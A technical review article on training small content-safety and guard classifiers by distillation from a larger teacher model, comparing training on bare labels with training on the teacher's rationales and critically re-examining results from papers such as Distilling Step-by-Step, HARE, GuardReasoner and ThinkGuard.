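# Training Small Content-Safety Classifiers on a Teacher's Explanations or on Its Labels Alone

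## Labels, rationales and the ways to train on them

A content-safety classifier is a model that judges whether a content policy allows a piece of text, such as a comment on a social network or a request to a chatbot. The policy is a written set of rules that states what the service permits and what it bans, usually with exceptions. A guard model is a classifier that judges the prompts sent to a language model or the responses it produces. A bare label is the verdict alone, "safe" or "unsafe". Some classifiers also write a rationale, which is reasoning that connects the content and the policy to the verdict.

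A large language model can do this work straight from a written policy, but running one on every message is slow and expensive. Open guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need seconds per request on an ordinary CPU, as Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues note in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026). They ran Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, over roughly 97,000 prompts, which took about eight hours on a small graphics card. Then they trained much smaller classifiers to reproduce its verdicts. This procedure is called distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. One student, with 66 million parameters, answers in about 24 milliseconds on a desktop CPU. Another, with half a billion parameters, is one-sixteenth the teacher's size and blocked 70.8% of the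 harmful prompts in their test, compared with the teacher's 73.6%. It wrongly blocked 3.8% of the harmless ones, compared with the teacher's 4.8% (a gap within the margin of error).

Those students learned from verdicts only. In *Position*, Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) call this response-only distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's outputs without receiving the reasoning behind them. But a teacher that can classify a post can usually also explain its verdict by generating some more text. Training the student on that explanation might make it more accurate, but it might also pass on unwanted habits from the teacher.

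### The two losses

Training adjusts the student's weights to make a number, the loss, smaller. For $N$ pieces of content $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$, the label-only loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the student and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the target output. A student that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that item; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3. A two-way label carries at most one bit of information, about a post that may run to hundreds of words.

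Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, added a second term for the teacher's rationale $r_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, r_i\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale term counts. The two terms train one student on two tasks, and a short prefix on the input tells it which task to do. In deployment, an operator can request only the label, so the student spends no compute on generating a rationale.

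Their main teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and their smallest student had 220 million. Two of their four benchmarks tested whether one sentence follows from another, one contained commonsense questions and one arithmetic word problems. None was a moderation task. With human labels in both conditions, adding PaLM's rationales raised the small student's score from 43.6% to 49.6% on the harder inference set, from 62.6% to 65.5% on arithmetic, and by about one point on the other two. The saving in data was more striking. On the easier inference set, training on an eighth of the examples with rationales beat training on the full set without them. Rationales from a teacher with 20 billion parameters helped less. Hsieh and colleagues suspected that these rationales were of lower quality, but left the effect of rationale quality to future work. They also warned that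 a student can inherit its teacher's biases.

The weighting of label and rationale matters more than it looks. Suppose, for example, that the label is one token (the unit of text a model writes, roughly a short word) and the rationale is forty. If the trainer joins them and averages the loss over all 41 tokens, the label supplies one term in 41, or 2.4%. Its share of the loss can shrink further late in training. If the label token has a loss of 0.3 and each rationale token has a loss of 1.5, the label accounts for 0.3 out of 60.3, or about 0.5%. Training then goes almost entirely into reproducing the teacher's wording. The trainer can correct this by using separate loss terms and multiplying the rationale term by a weight $\lambda$. For label and rationale to count equally when their tokens are equally difficult, $\lambda$ should be 1/40 if each term sums over its tokens, or 1 if each term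 averages over them. Two experiments that both report $\lambda = 1$ can therefore weight the rationale quite differently.

Hsieh and colleagues also trained the student to write the rationale and then the label as a single string. This did worse than separate tasks on all four benchmarks, and slightly worse than labels alone on two of them. The rationale may have outweighed the label in training, or the student may have done worse because it had to generate its own rationale before it could answer.

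### Where the rationale goes

In the rationale-first format, the student writes its reasoning and then its verdict. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the reasoning can change the verdict. For example, once the student has written that the author is repeating someone else's words, "safe" becomes more likely. A bad step in the reasoning affects the verdict in the same way, and the operator has to wait for the whole text. During training, the rationale has usually revealed the label before the student reaches it, so the student learns little about the content itself from the label token.

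Student models have changed since 2023, and training them on a teacher's worked reasoning no longer always helps. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) trained students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on teachers' worked solutions to mathematics problems. In most configurations, the students did worse than before training. On 15 other reasoning tasks, chosen because teachers far outscored students on them, students improved in most configurations. The earlier studies the researchers re-examined had compared trained students only with each other, not with the untrained student, which hid the decline.

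In the label-first format, the student gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason can affect the verdict only through training, by shaping weights that also produce the label. This order suits operators because they can act on the label without waiting for the explanation. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025), a paper from the company FutureAGI, reports a median of 65 milliseconds from input to label on text and 653 milliseconds to the end of the explanation. The system it describes blocks or passes the message once the label is produced and files the explanation for audit. Such an explanation comes after the decision and may not describe how the student reached it.

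When the rationale is a separate task, as in Hsieh and colleagues' method, the model never produces the label and rationale in the same output. Training on rationales therefore again affects the label only by changing the model's weights. An operator can still request a rationale, but it isn't guaranteed to agree with the label.

Some trainers use rationales only during training. RAKSHAK, a toxicity classifier from *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026), is trained on messages with the teacher's rationale attached but receives only the message in use. Its developers acknowledge this mismatch. Another risk is that if the rationale reveals the label, the student can take the answer from it and has less need to learn from the message.

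### Who supplies the label and who supplies the reason

Two set-ups are called training on a teacher's explanations, and people mix them up. In one, the teacher supplies both labels and rationales. A label-only student and a rationale student then learn from the same labels, mistakes included, so any difference between them comes from the rationales. In the other, the labels come from people or an existing dataset and the teacher adds only rationales, so the label-only student receives nothing from the teacher. If the rationale student does better, part of the gain may come from having any help from a much larger model, and the result can't show that the teacher's rationales help more than its labels would have. Hsieh and colleagues ran both set-ups and found gains in both. Protect falls between the two because Avinash and colleagues started with existing labels and had Google's Gemini 2.5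 Pro propose corrections, which changed about 21% of them.

It also matters whether the teacher was shown the correct label before writing its rationale. For a label-shown rationale, the teacher receives the correct label and has to justify it. Every item gets a rationale that supports the correct label, but the teacher will produce a justification whether or not the policy contains one. For an answer-blind rationale, the teacher has to reach the label itself, and some of its answers will be wrong. The procedure that Kajitsuka and colleagues set out keeps only the items on which the teacher's answer matches the true one, but it does not check the reasoning.

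### A quoted slur

Suppose a policy bans slurs that target people but allows anyone to quote a slur to report abuse. The teacher misreads the policy and flags every quoted slur. Let X stand for the slur.

| Post | Verdict under the policy | Teacher's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Get out of here, you X." | unsafe | unsafe |
| "My manager called me an X today. Where do I report him?" | safe | unsafe |
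| "My manager was rude today. Where do I report him?" | safe | safe |

The simplest rule a student can learn from the teacher's labels alone is that X means unsafe, and this rule fits every row. If the student's input also includes the policy text, training on these labels teaches it to ignore the exception.

Correct labels from people do better, since the second row now shows that X alone doesn't make a post unsafe. But these labels still fit several rules that only more examples can eliminate. X might be unsafe only next to "you", or the word "report" might make a post safe, a rule that would let through "report this X to the police".

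A correct rationale for the second post would read: "The author repeats a slur that someone else used, in order to report it, and the policy allows that." Because it identifies the feature that matters and the clause that applies, one such example can teach a classifier as much as many labels. The false rationale, "The post contains a slur", misleads the classifier just as efficiently, because it explicitly identifies the wrong feature.

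The teacher's verdict on the first post is correct, but its reason, "contains a slur", is a bad one. Checking the answer-blind teacher's verdicts against human labels removes its mistake on the second post but keeps the first post and its bad reason. If the filter removes every quotation in this way, slurs will appear in the training set only in unsafe posts, each with the same faulty explanation and no counterexample. A teacher shown the label would at least have to explain why the second post is safe. It might identify the exception for quotations, but it might instead cite the polite tone, and a student that learns this will label polite abuse as safe.

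Real models make this sort of mistake. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on replies that quote hateful claims in order to reject them, which TikTok's rules, for example, exempt. GPT-4, the best model they tested, mistook the quoted claim for the writer's own in 20% of the replies to hate speech. Explaining the difference between quoting a claim and making it in the prompt reduced these errors.

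Newer models still have this problem. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited eight models on 300 posts with slurs that a community may have reclaimed. WildGuard, an open guard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its developers built it for chatbot traffic rather than free-standing posts. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations adopted the definitions' vocabulary, whichever verdict they supported. But the verdicts moved towards human judgement for some models and away from it for others. A teacher can evidently repeat a policy's wording without applying the policy, so a rationale in that wording is weak evidence of a correct reading.

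### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The flagged quotations are a systematic error, meaning that the teacher makes the same mistake whenever the same feature appears. Random errors don't depend on a post's features. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 posts quote a slur to report it. A teacher that flips 10% of its labels at random is 90% accurate. A teacher that wrongly flags all 1,000 quotations but labels every other post correctly is 98% accurate.

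Yet the random teacher is the better one to learn quotations from. About 900 of its 1,000 labels on them read "safe", so the student learns to give such posts a 10% chance of being unsafe, and with the usual cut-off at 50% it passes them all. The systematic teacher labels all 1,000 "unsafe", and more data of the same kind only makes the student surer. The same should hold for reasons: a thousand rationales that go wrong in a thousand ways leave no consistent lesson, whereas "contains a slur" a thousand times over does. (Averaging has limits. It needs plenty of similar posts and a student that doesn't simply memorise them.)

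In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that a linear student with a squared-error loss inherits the part of its teachers' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Fine-tuned language models are not linear learners, so these numbers don't carry over to them, but the idea probably does. That would be a problem for small moderation models, because "contains a slur" is about the easiest rule to represent, while the correct rule depends on who is speaking, about whom and why. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied students larger than their teachers, likewise compared errors that a student can imitate with random noise and concluded that the structure of the mistakes matters as well as their number.

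*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how easily such a pattern can go unnoticed. On 1.25 million news comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Yue and Vance also show that overall agreement with human labels does not reveal the bias. A team that picked its teacher by agreement would miss the problem and train its student on many friendly comments labeled "toxic".

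### What the scores can and cannot separate

Most experiments on guards report F1. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe items judged correctly and the share of safe items judged correctly. Both are more informative than plain accuracy when unsafe items are rare. If 500 of 10,000 posts are unsafe, a classifier that passes every post is 95% accurate but has an F1 of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

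Neither F1 nor balanced accuracy reveals a misread clause well. A classifier that flags 600 of those 10,000 posts, 400 of them correctly, has an F1 of 0.727 and a balanced accuracy of 0.889. If 20 of its 200 false alarms are quoted slurs, and correcting the misreading lets all 20 pass, F1 rises to 0.741 and balanced accuracy to 0.891. Differences between two training runs can easily hide a change that small.

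Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their teacher away from the test set, because otherwise every score would measure agreement with the teacher. In Protect, Avinash and colleagues trained the same small model in four formats and found bare labels best for toxicity, privacy and prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions). For toxicity, the F1 on violations was 0.839 with labels alone, 0.812 label-first and 0.800 rationale-first. For sexism, label-first scored highest, at 0.907 against 0.896 for bare labels. But the 48,218 texts that Gemini reviewed are the training and test texts combined, so Gemini influenced the test labels too. A higher score could mean that a student reads the policy better or that it copies Gemini more closely.

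### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that rationales teach the student how to interpret the policy by showing which feature of the content matters under which clause. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes interpreting a policy from memorising it. If the hypothesis is right, a student trained on rationales should outperform one trained on labels alone mainly where surface wording is a poor guide to how the policy applies, as with quoted slurs, and much less on plain abuse. It should also cope better with a custom policy that differs from the one it trained on. For example, if the exception for quotations is deleted, it should start to flag quoted slurs. The advantage should disappear if the trainer replaces each rationale with one from another post. If it doesn't, the student was probably benefiting from something else, such as extra practice on text of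 the right kind.

The other hypothesis is that rationales pass on the teacher's bad justifications. If so, the student's mistakes should resemble the teacher's more closely than a label-only student's do, and over-flagging (marking harmless content as unsafe) should increase around the cues the teacher favours. The student should also sometimes give wrong reasons for correct verdicts. Scores on a test labelled by the teacher could rise under either hypothesis.

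A single student may support both claims if its teacher understands quotations but misreads "you". The cleanest test therefore keeps every label correct and varies only the rationales. Suppose one student trains on correct labels with rationales such as "contains a slur", and another trains on the same labels alone. If the first student flags more quotations, the rationales must have caused the difference.

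## Toxic-comment classifiers trained on model explanations, 2023

The first experiments that trained moderation models on a larger model's explanations date from 2023. The teachers were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the students learned to match annotators' labels for toxicity or hate, not to apply a written policy with exceptions. The method is still in use, though the models have been superseded. Researchers ask a large model for a verdict and a reason, compare the verdict with a human label, and discard the reason if the two disagree.

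### Asking again with a narrower definition

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as their teacher and found that it flagged too much. When they asked it to rate a comment's toxicity out of 100, it called the comment toxic at any rating above zero. Their remedy, Decision-Tree-of-Thought prompting, asks a narrower question whenever the model seems unsure:

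1. The first prompt contains a general definition of toxic content and the comment. ChatGPT answers yes or no, gives a rating and briefly explains itself.
2. A rating of 0, or of 90 and above, counts as confident, and the procedure stops.
3. For any other rating, a second prompt asks which subcategory, such as hate speech or biased content, best fits the rationale that ChatGPT has just written.
4. A third prompt replaces the general definition with the one for that subcategory and asks, for example, whether the comment contains hate speech. The tree has only two levels, so this answer and its rationale are final.

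ChatGPT gives its answer before its rationale in each round, so the first rationale can affect the outcome only through the choice of the next definition. The tree raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 2.3 to 3.1 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting on three public datasets. To generate rationales for training the students, Zhang and colleagues also added six similar comments to the prompt, three toxic and three harmless, with explanations. Any advantage of these rationales may therefore come from the examples as well as the tree.

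### One loss that trusts the teacher and one that checks it

Without human labels, the loss has the same two terms as the one Hsieh and colleagues used, and training has to treat both ChatGPT's answer $\hat{y}_i$ and its rationale $r_i$ as correct.

With a human label $y_i$ for each comment, the student always learns that label and learns the rationale only if ChatGPT's answer matched it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\ell(f(x_i),\, y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\;\ell(f(x_i),\, r_i)\big]$$

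The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$ is 1 when $\hat{y}_i$ and $y_i$ agree and 0 otherwise. Each $\ell$ is a loss averaged over its tokens, and $\lambda$ is 1, so the label and the rationale count equally. The student writes the label before the rationale.

This filter removes rationales unevenly. On the test posts from SBIC, a collection of social media posts annotated for bias against groups, ChatGPT's accuracy and F1 imply that it wrongly flagged about 198 of 500 harmless posts and missed about 82 of 500 toxic ones. If its error rates were the same on the training posts, about 40% of the harmless posts reached the student without a rationale, compared with 16% of the toxic ones. Those harmless posts were the ones ChatGPT had mistaken for toxic, where a good explanation would have been most useful.

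### Small gains from rationales, large gains from labels

The main student was FastChat-T5, with 3 billion parameters. Besides SBIC, Zhang and colleagues used Toxigen, which consists of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3, and DynaHate, which people and models built together in several rounds. The student trained on about 9,000 statements from Toxigen and 4,000 from each of the others. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

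| Labels | Rationales | Toxigen | SBIC | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | none | 85.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Human | step-by-step prompt | 87.3 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Human | decision tree | 87.5 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| ChatGPT | none | 81.9 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| ChatGPT | step-by-step prompt | 81.8 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| ChatGPT | decision tree | 84.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |

The first three rows are the best comparison in the paper because they hold the student, the posts and the labels fixed. Decision-tree rationales added between 1.1 and 2.5 points, or about 23 statements on Toxigen, 14 on DynaHate and 11 on SBIC. The gain on SBIC could be due to chance, since a score of 85% on 1,000 posts has a sampling margin of about two points either way and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. The "up to 16.9%" improvement in the abstract is instead the gain over ChatGPT itself by the student trained on human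 labels and rationales.

Replacing ChatGPT's labels with human ones helped far more, raising the label-only student's score on SBIC by 19 points. In the last three rows, part of the apparent benefit of rationales may also come from better labels, because the decision tree improves ChatGPT's answers as well as its rationales.

The published accuracy and F1 scores also show that the gains come almost entirely from fewer false alarms, since every student in the table caught about 90% of the toxic SBIC posts. Of the 500 harmless posts, the student trained on human labels alone wrongly flagged 110, and the one also given decision-tree rationales flagged 100. With ChatGPT's labels, the counts were 302 without rationales and 261 with them. ChatGPT's explanations didn't worsen its students' over-flagging, although they might have been expected to because ChatGPT itself over-flags.

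Zhang and colleagues then tested the Toxigen-trained students on the other datasets, measuring AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one. With human labels, decision-tree rationales raised AUC by 2 points on SBIC and lowered it slightly on DynaHate. With ChatGPT's labels and unfiltered step-by-step rationales, AUC fell by about 4 points on both but rose by 2 points on a private Amazon dataset. Of the paper's results, these losses come closest to showing that unfiltered rationales do harm.

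Smaller students also gained less. On Toxigen, decision-tree rationales raised the score of a student with 770 million parameters by 0.8 points and that of one with 220 million by 0.3 points, or about three statements. For students of the smaller size, which take the least compute to run, that gain would hardly justify the extra work.

### Reasoning in training, none in use

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation* that including reasoning in the training data reduces overfitting, even when the deployed model writes no reasoning. Later guard models such as DT-Guard are also trained on reasoning but do not write it when deployed.

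Ma and colleagues' training set had 7,200 Chinese texts in six categories, five of them harmful. GPT-4 wrote an analysis of each text, picked out any harmful phrase and then named a category. The researchers withheld the human labels from GPT-4 because they feared it would invent reasons to fit them, and used the labels only to check its answers. The students were Baichuan2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which wrote their reasoning before their answers.

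The researchers tried four ways of handling GPT-4's mistakes. Keeping everything gave the 7B student an average F1 of 71.5 (on a scale of 100), close to GPT-4's own 72.3. Dropping the items it got wrong raised the student's score to 76.3. Asking GPT-4 to try again and keeping every new answer gave 74.6, while asking again and dropping the items that were still wrong gave 76.8. The 13B student's scores followed the same pattern. Dropping an item removes both a wrong label and its rationale, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement comes from better rationales. On hate speech from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, the students with the strictest filter scored 1 to 3 points below those with no filter. Some of the gain on the original test may therefore have come from fitting that test's labels more closely.

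When GPT-4 chose the wrong category, Ma and colleagues told it so and had it try again, which left five other categories. In a task with only "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, the same message would reveal the answer, so the teacher would know the correct label before writing its new explanation.

When asked for the category alone, without reasoning, the 7B student trained on the filtered data had an F1 of 74.4, down from 76.3, and the 13B student had 76.8, up from 76.2. Writing out the reasoning therefore made little difference for categories in the training set. On a separate test of chatbot answers, which included categories missing from the training data, leaving it out sometimes lowered scores more. The score for disclosure of private information was 80 with reasoning and 66 without it. These tests show that a trained student can do without writing out its reasoning, but because they change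 only how the student answers, they can't show that training on reasoning was necessary.

The evidence for that is weak and comes from students trained on labels alone. On unfamiliar data, the 13B label-only student put every item in the same class. Ma and colleagues also give examples of harmless texts that a label-only student flagged as discriminatory and a student trained with reasoning passed. One praised Malaysian Indians for the number of languages they speak, and another was a swimming commentary that mentioned a Black athlete. These errors look like the result of a shortcut that a good rationale should prevent.

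But the two kinds of student also differed in their training data. The label-only students learned from the human labels of the full training set, while the others learned from GPT-4's answers or from the items it had answered correctly. None of the score tables includes a label-only student. A model that gives one answer to everything has failed in training, perhaps because the learning rate was too high or training ran too long. Outperforming it is weak evidence of how much rationales would add to a label-only student that had trained properly.

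### Explanations from people and from GPT-3.5

In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared human-written with model-written explanations on two datasets, SBIC and Implicit Hate. They trained five students from the T5 and GPT-2 families in four ways: on labels alone, on labels with annotators' notes, on labels with GPT-3.5's explanations, and on labels with explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing the notes. The label always came before any explanation. Compared with labels alone, GPT-3.5's explanations raised F1 in all 20 comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.9 points. The annotators' notes changed it by −1.4 to +1.7 points. Yang and colleagues think the notes skip steps in the reasoning. For example, the note on a joke about picking cotton states the racist message but omits the history needed to understand the joke.

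These comparisons hold the student, posts and labels fixed, but probably not the amount of training. GPT-3.5 wrote four explanations for each SBIC post and eight for each Implicit Hate post, so the students trained on explanations learned from much more text and may have seen each label more often.

Results on unfamiliar data were mixed. When the researchers trained a student on SBIC and tested it on DynaHate, GPT-3.5's explanations raised its F1 from 67.4 to 75.2 and its accuracy from 64.4% to 68.1%. Together, these figures imply that for every 1,000 posts, the student caught 114 more hateful ones and wrongly flagged 77 more harmless ones. On another dataset, HateXplain, it wrongly flagged 26 fewer per 1,000. Yang and colleagues noticed that their students had become more sensitive to potentially harmful terms. Students trained on either kind of GPT-3.5 explanation flagged a joke about Alzheimer's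 disease that the annotators had labelled inoffensive.

A later experiment casts doubt on the label-first format. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained students on Chinese tasks such as stance detection and reading comprehension, with three random seeds. A student with half a billion parameters averaged 73.4 when trained on labels alone and 68.1 when the rationale followed the label. Only training with separate, equally weighted losses for label and rationale consistently beat labels alone, and this student averaged 77.0 with it. Zhang and colleagues balanced their loss in much the same way, which may partly explain why their method worked.

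### What a label check lets through

Yang and colleagues used the same filter as Zhang and colleagues, and argued that it reduces biases that human annotators don't share. The filter can do this only where a bias produces a wrong verdict. A bad reason, like "contains a slur" in the earlier example, still passes if the verdict is correct.

The trained students can label a post correctly but give a false explanation, a problem that later audits measured directly. One of HARE's "success cases" is a racist post that invokes Nietzsche and misspells his name. Both students correctly labeled it offensive. One student's explanation described Nietzsche as known for his role in the Holocaust, which began four decades after his death, and the other's described him as a prominent figure in the American Revolution.

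The filter also discards good reasoning. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question from someone who wanted to know how to respond to colleagues' racist remarks. GPT-4 correctly described the writer as wanting to solve the problem, not spread abuse, but classified the question as discrimination. A label check would remove this sound analysis along with the wrong label. Annotators' mistakes have the same effect. *HateXScore* (2026) describes a post in Implicit Hate that reads "hate white people" and is labelled "non-hateful". A model classified it as hateful and gave a well-grounded explanation, which the filter would discard.

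Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, tested the filter directly on misinformation, where they describe it as common practice. They removed one step at a time from each rationale and measured whether a model became more or less confident in the verdict. In rationales with correct verdicts, about 43% of the steps had counted against the verdict. In those with wrong verdicts the share was about 42%, so on this measure the label check barely separates good rationales from bad ones. (The measure captures a step's influence on the model and not whether the step is true.)

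They then trained a 4-billion-parameter student on about 200,000 rationales chosen by their own measure. On four tests, it was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the same student trained on a similar number of rationales from one teacher, filtered only by label. The chosen rationales came from three teachers, so variety may explain part of the difference. Their label-only student scored 40% on a test where always answering "real" would have scored 67%, so it is a poor baseline, much like the one in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

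Later hate-speech projects added other safeguards. For *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) had people curate GPT-3.5's explanations for a collection of 52,000 posts. *SMARTER* (2025) prompts models to explain deliberately wrong labels as well as correct ones, then trains them to prefer the explanations of the correct labels. This method depends on the models generating an argument for whatever label they are given.

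## GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard: guards taught to explain their verdicts

Two papers applied the same idea to guard models. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained guards to reason before giving a verdict. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained one to give its verdict and then write a critique justifying it. Both report large leads over Llama Guard 3, about 21 points of F1 for *GuardReasoner* and 16 points of accuracy for *ThinkGuard*. Both also trained a guard on labels alone, and those comparisons show that most of each lead has little to do with explanations.

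### GPT-4o writes the reasoning

GuardReasoner gives three verdicts on a chatbot exchange: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused the request. Liu and colleagues took their training items from four labeled public datasets: 86,759 from WildGuardTrain (the WildGuard model's training set), 27,186 from BeaverTails, 10,798 from Aegis, and 2,801 from ToxicChat.

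GPT-4o received each prompt, the response and the correct labels, and wrote the steps that lead to those labels, so all of its rationales are label-shown. It was told to think step by step, keep each step as small as possible, make the reasoning consistent with the conclusion and follow a set format. This produced 127,544 items with 460,659 steps, or about 3.6 per item.

### Training on the reasoning, then on hard cases

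The students were general-purpose Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, which Liu and colleagues call reasoning supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to write GPT-4o's reasoning steps and then the labels as a single string. The finished 8B guard writes about 260 tokens per item, while a label-only guard writes 17. If every token counts equally in the loss, the labels account for about a fifteenth of it.

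The second stage concentrates on items that the guard gets right only some of the time:

1. The guard answers each training item several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Three more guards, each trained on a different part of the data, do the same, which brings in items that the main guard would not have found difficult.
3. An item counts as hard if its answers include both correct and incorrect ones.
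4. For each hard item, the researchers pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, each with its reasoning, and train the guard to prefer the correct one.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For content $x$, a correct answer with reasoning $r^+$ and verdict $y^+$, and an incorrect one with $r^-$ and $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^+, y^+ \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^-, y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

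Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the guard gives to an answer, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the guard makes the correct answer more likely, and the incorrect one less likely, than the frozen copy did. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the guard stays to that copy. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how often the sampled answers were wrong:

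$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{incorrect}} - k_{\text{correct}},\, \gamma)$$

where $k$ counts the answers of each kind and Norm scales the difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below 1. An item with three wrong answers out of four therefore counts for more than an item with one.

As in the label checks of 2023, an output in this stage counts as correct whenever its verdicts match the labels, so training can still reward bad reasoning. The guards also write the reasoning themselves, so any improvement at this stage isn't evidence that explanations from the teacher, GPT-4o, help.

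### The headline and the ablation

Liu and colleagues tested on 13 benchmarks and averaged F1 (out of 100) over the three tasks. GuardReasoner 8B scored 84.1, GPT-4o prompted to reason scored 78.6, and Llama Guard 3 scored 63.3. The abstract gives GuardReasoner's lead over GPT-4o as 5.74 points, but the paper's table gives 5.47. The lead is less impressive because GuardReasoner was trained on the datasets' labels, which GPT-4o, its teacher, did not have at test time. WildGuard, which writes no reasoning, also beat GPT-4o, with 82.0.

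The ablation is more informative, since it trains the same Llama model in several ways. These are the 8B scores, with Llama Guard 3 added for comparison:

| Guard | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |
| Labels, WildGuardTrain only | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
| Labels, all four datasets | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
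| Reasoning, all four datasets | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
| Reasoning, then preference training | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

So there is a label-only guard with the same base model and source data. The four datasets as listed hold 2,281 more ToxicChat items than the reasoning set, but Liu and colleagues say both guards trained on the same number. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning added 15.9 points over the label-only guard. The gain was 9.2 points for the 3B model and 8.7 for the 1B. The paper reports 6.3 for the 1B model because it gives the label-only average as 74.71, but the three scores it lists average 72.28.

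Those numbers are big, but the label-only guard is suspiciously bad. Adding three datasets to WildGuardTrain made the 8B version 11 points worse, leaving it below the 1B and 3B versions. Nearly 70% of the 8B gain from reasoning comes from detecting refusals, where the label-only guard scored 56.6. The gain on detecting harmful responses was 0.3 points.

The gains also vary between sizes. Reasoning added 14.2 points on prompts at 8B but only 2.0 at 3B, and 12.5 points on responses at 3B but under half a point at the other two sizes. The reasoning guards score about the same at each size, so the variation comes from the label-only guards.

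One possible cause is missing labels. BeaverTails, for example, labels harm but not refusals, and a guard trained on many items without a refusal label may learn to leave that answer out. The output lengths fit this guess. The label-only guards averaged 20.1 tokens per item at 3B, 19.5 at 1B and 17.1 at 8B, and their refusal scores fall in the same order. This evidence is weak, because the words for different verdicts also vary in length.

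The reasoning guard's lead shrinks to 2.8 points at 8B, 1.8 at 3B and 2.1 at 1B when it is compared with the better of the two label-only scores on each task. This comparison slightly favors the label-only guards, since it chooses between them with hindsight. But a competent team training on labels would notice that its guard had lost the ability to spot refusals and would fix the data, so the benefit of the rationales is probably much closer to 2 or 3 points than to 16.

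Preference training added another 0.7 points at 8B and 1.0 at 1B. No guard in the ablation had preference training on verdicts alone, so this small gain may come from the extra training on hard items rather than from the reasoning. The 8B guard took 43% more GPU time to train than the label-only guard, and it takes 36 milliseconds per item on an Nvidia H100 instead of 14.

### ThinkGuard puts the verdict first

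Wen and colleagues started from Llama Guard 3 rather than a general-purpose model. They trained it further on 15,000 items from BeaverTails, whose labels also name the category of harm. GPT-4o and an open 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek wrote the critiques after seeing the labels.

In one printed example of this, a chatbot has explained how to ride the subway without paying, and the assigned category covers violence, incitement, and aiding and abetting. The DeepSeek model's text links the chatbot's answer to violence on the grounds that fare evasion can lead to confrontations if someone gets caught and resists, although "aiding" would have been enough to justify the category.

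The guard learns in two rounds of conversation, giving the verdict and any category in the first and writing the critique in the second. The loss is the sum of a verdict term and a critique term. As written in the paper, the critique term is summed over all critique tokens, with no weight to balance it against the verdict term. The same arrangement did badly in Shi and colleagues' label-first experiment, but not here.

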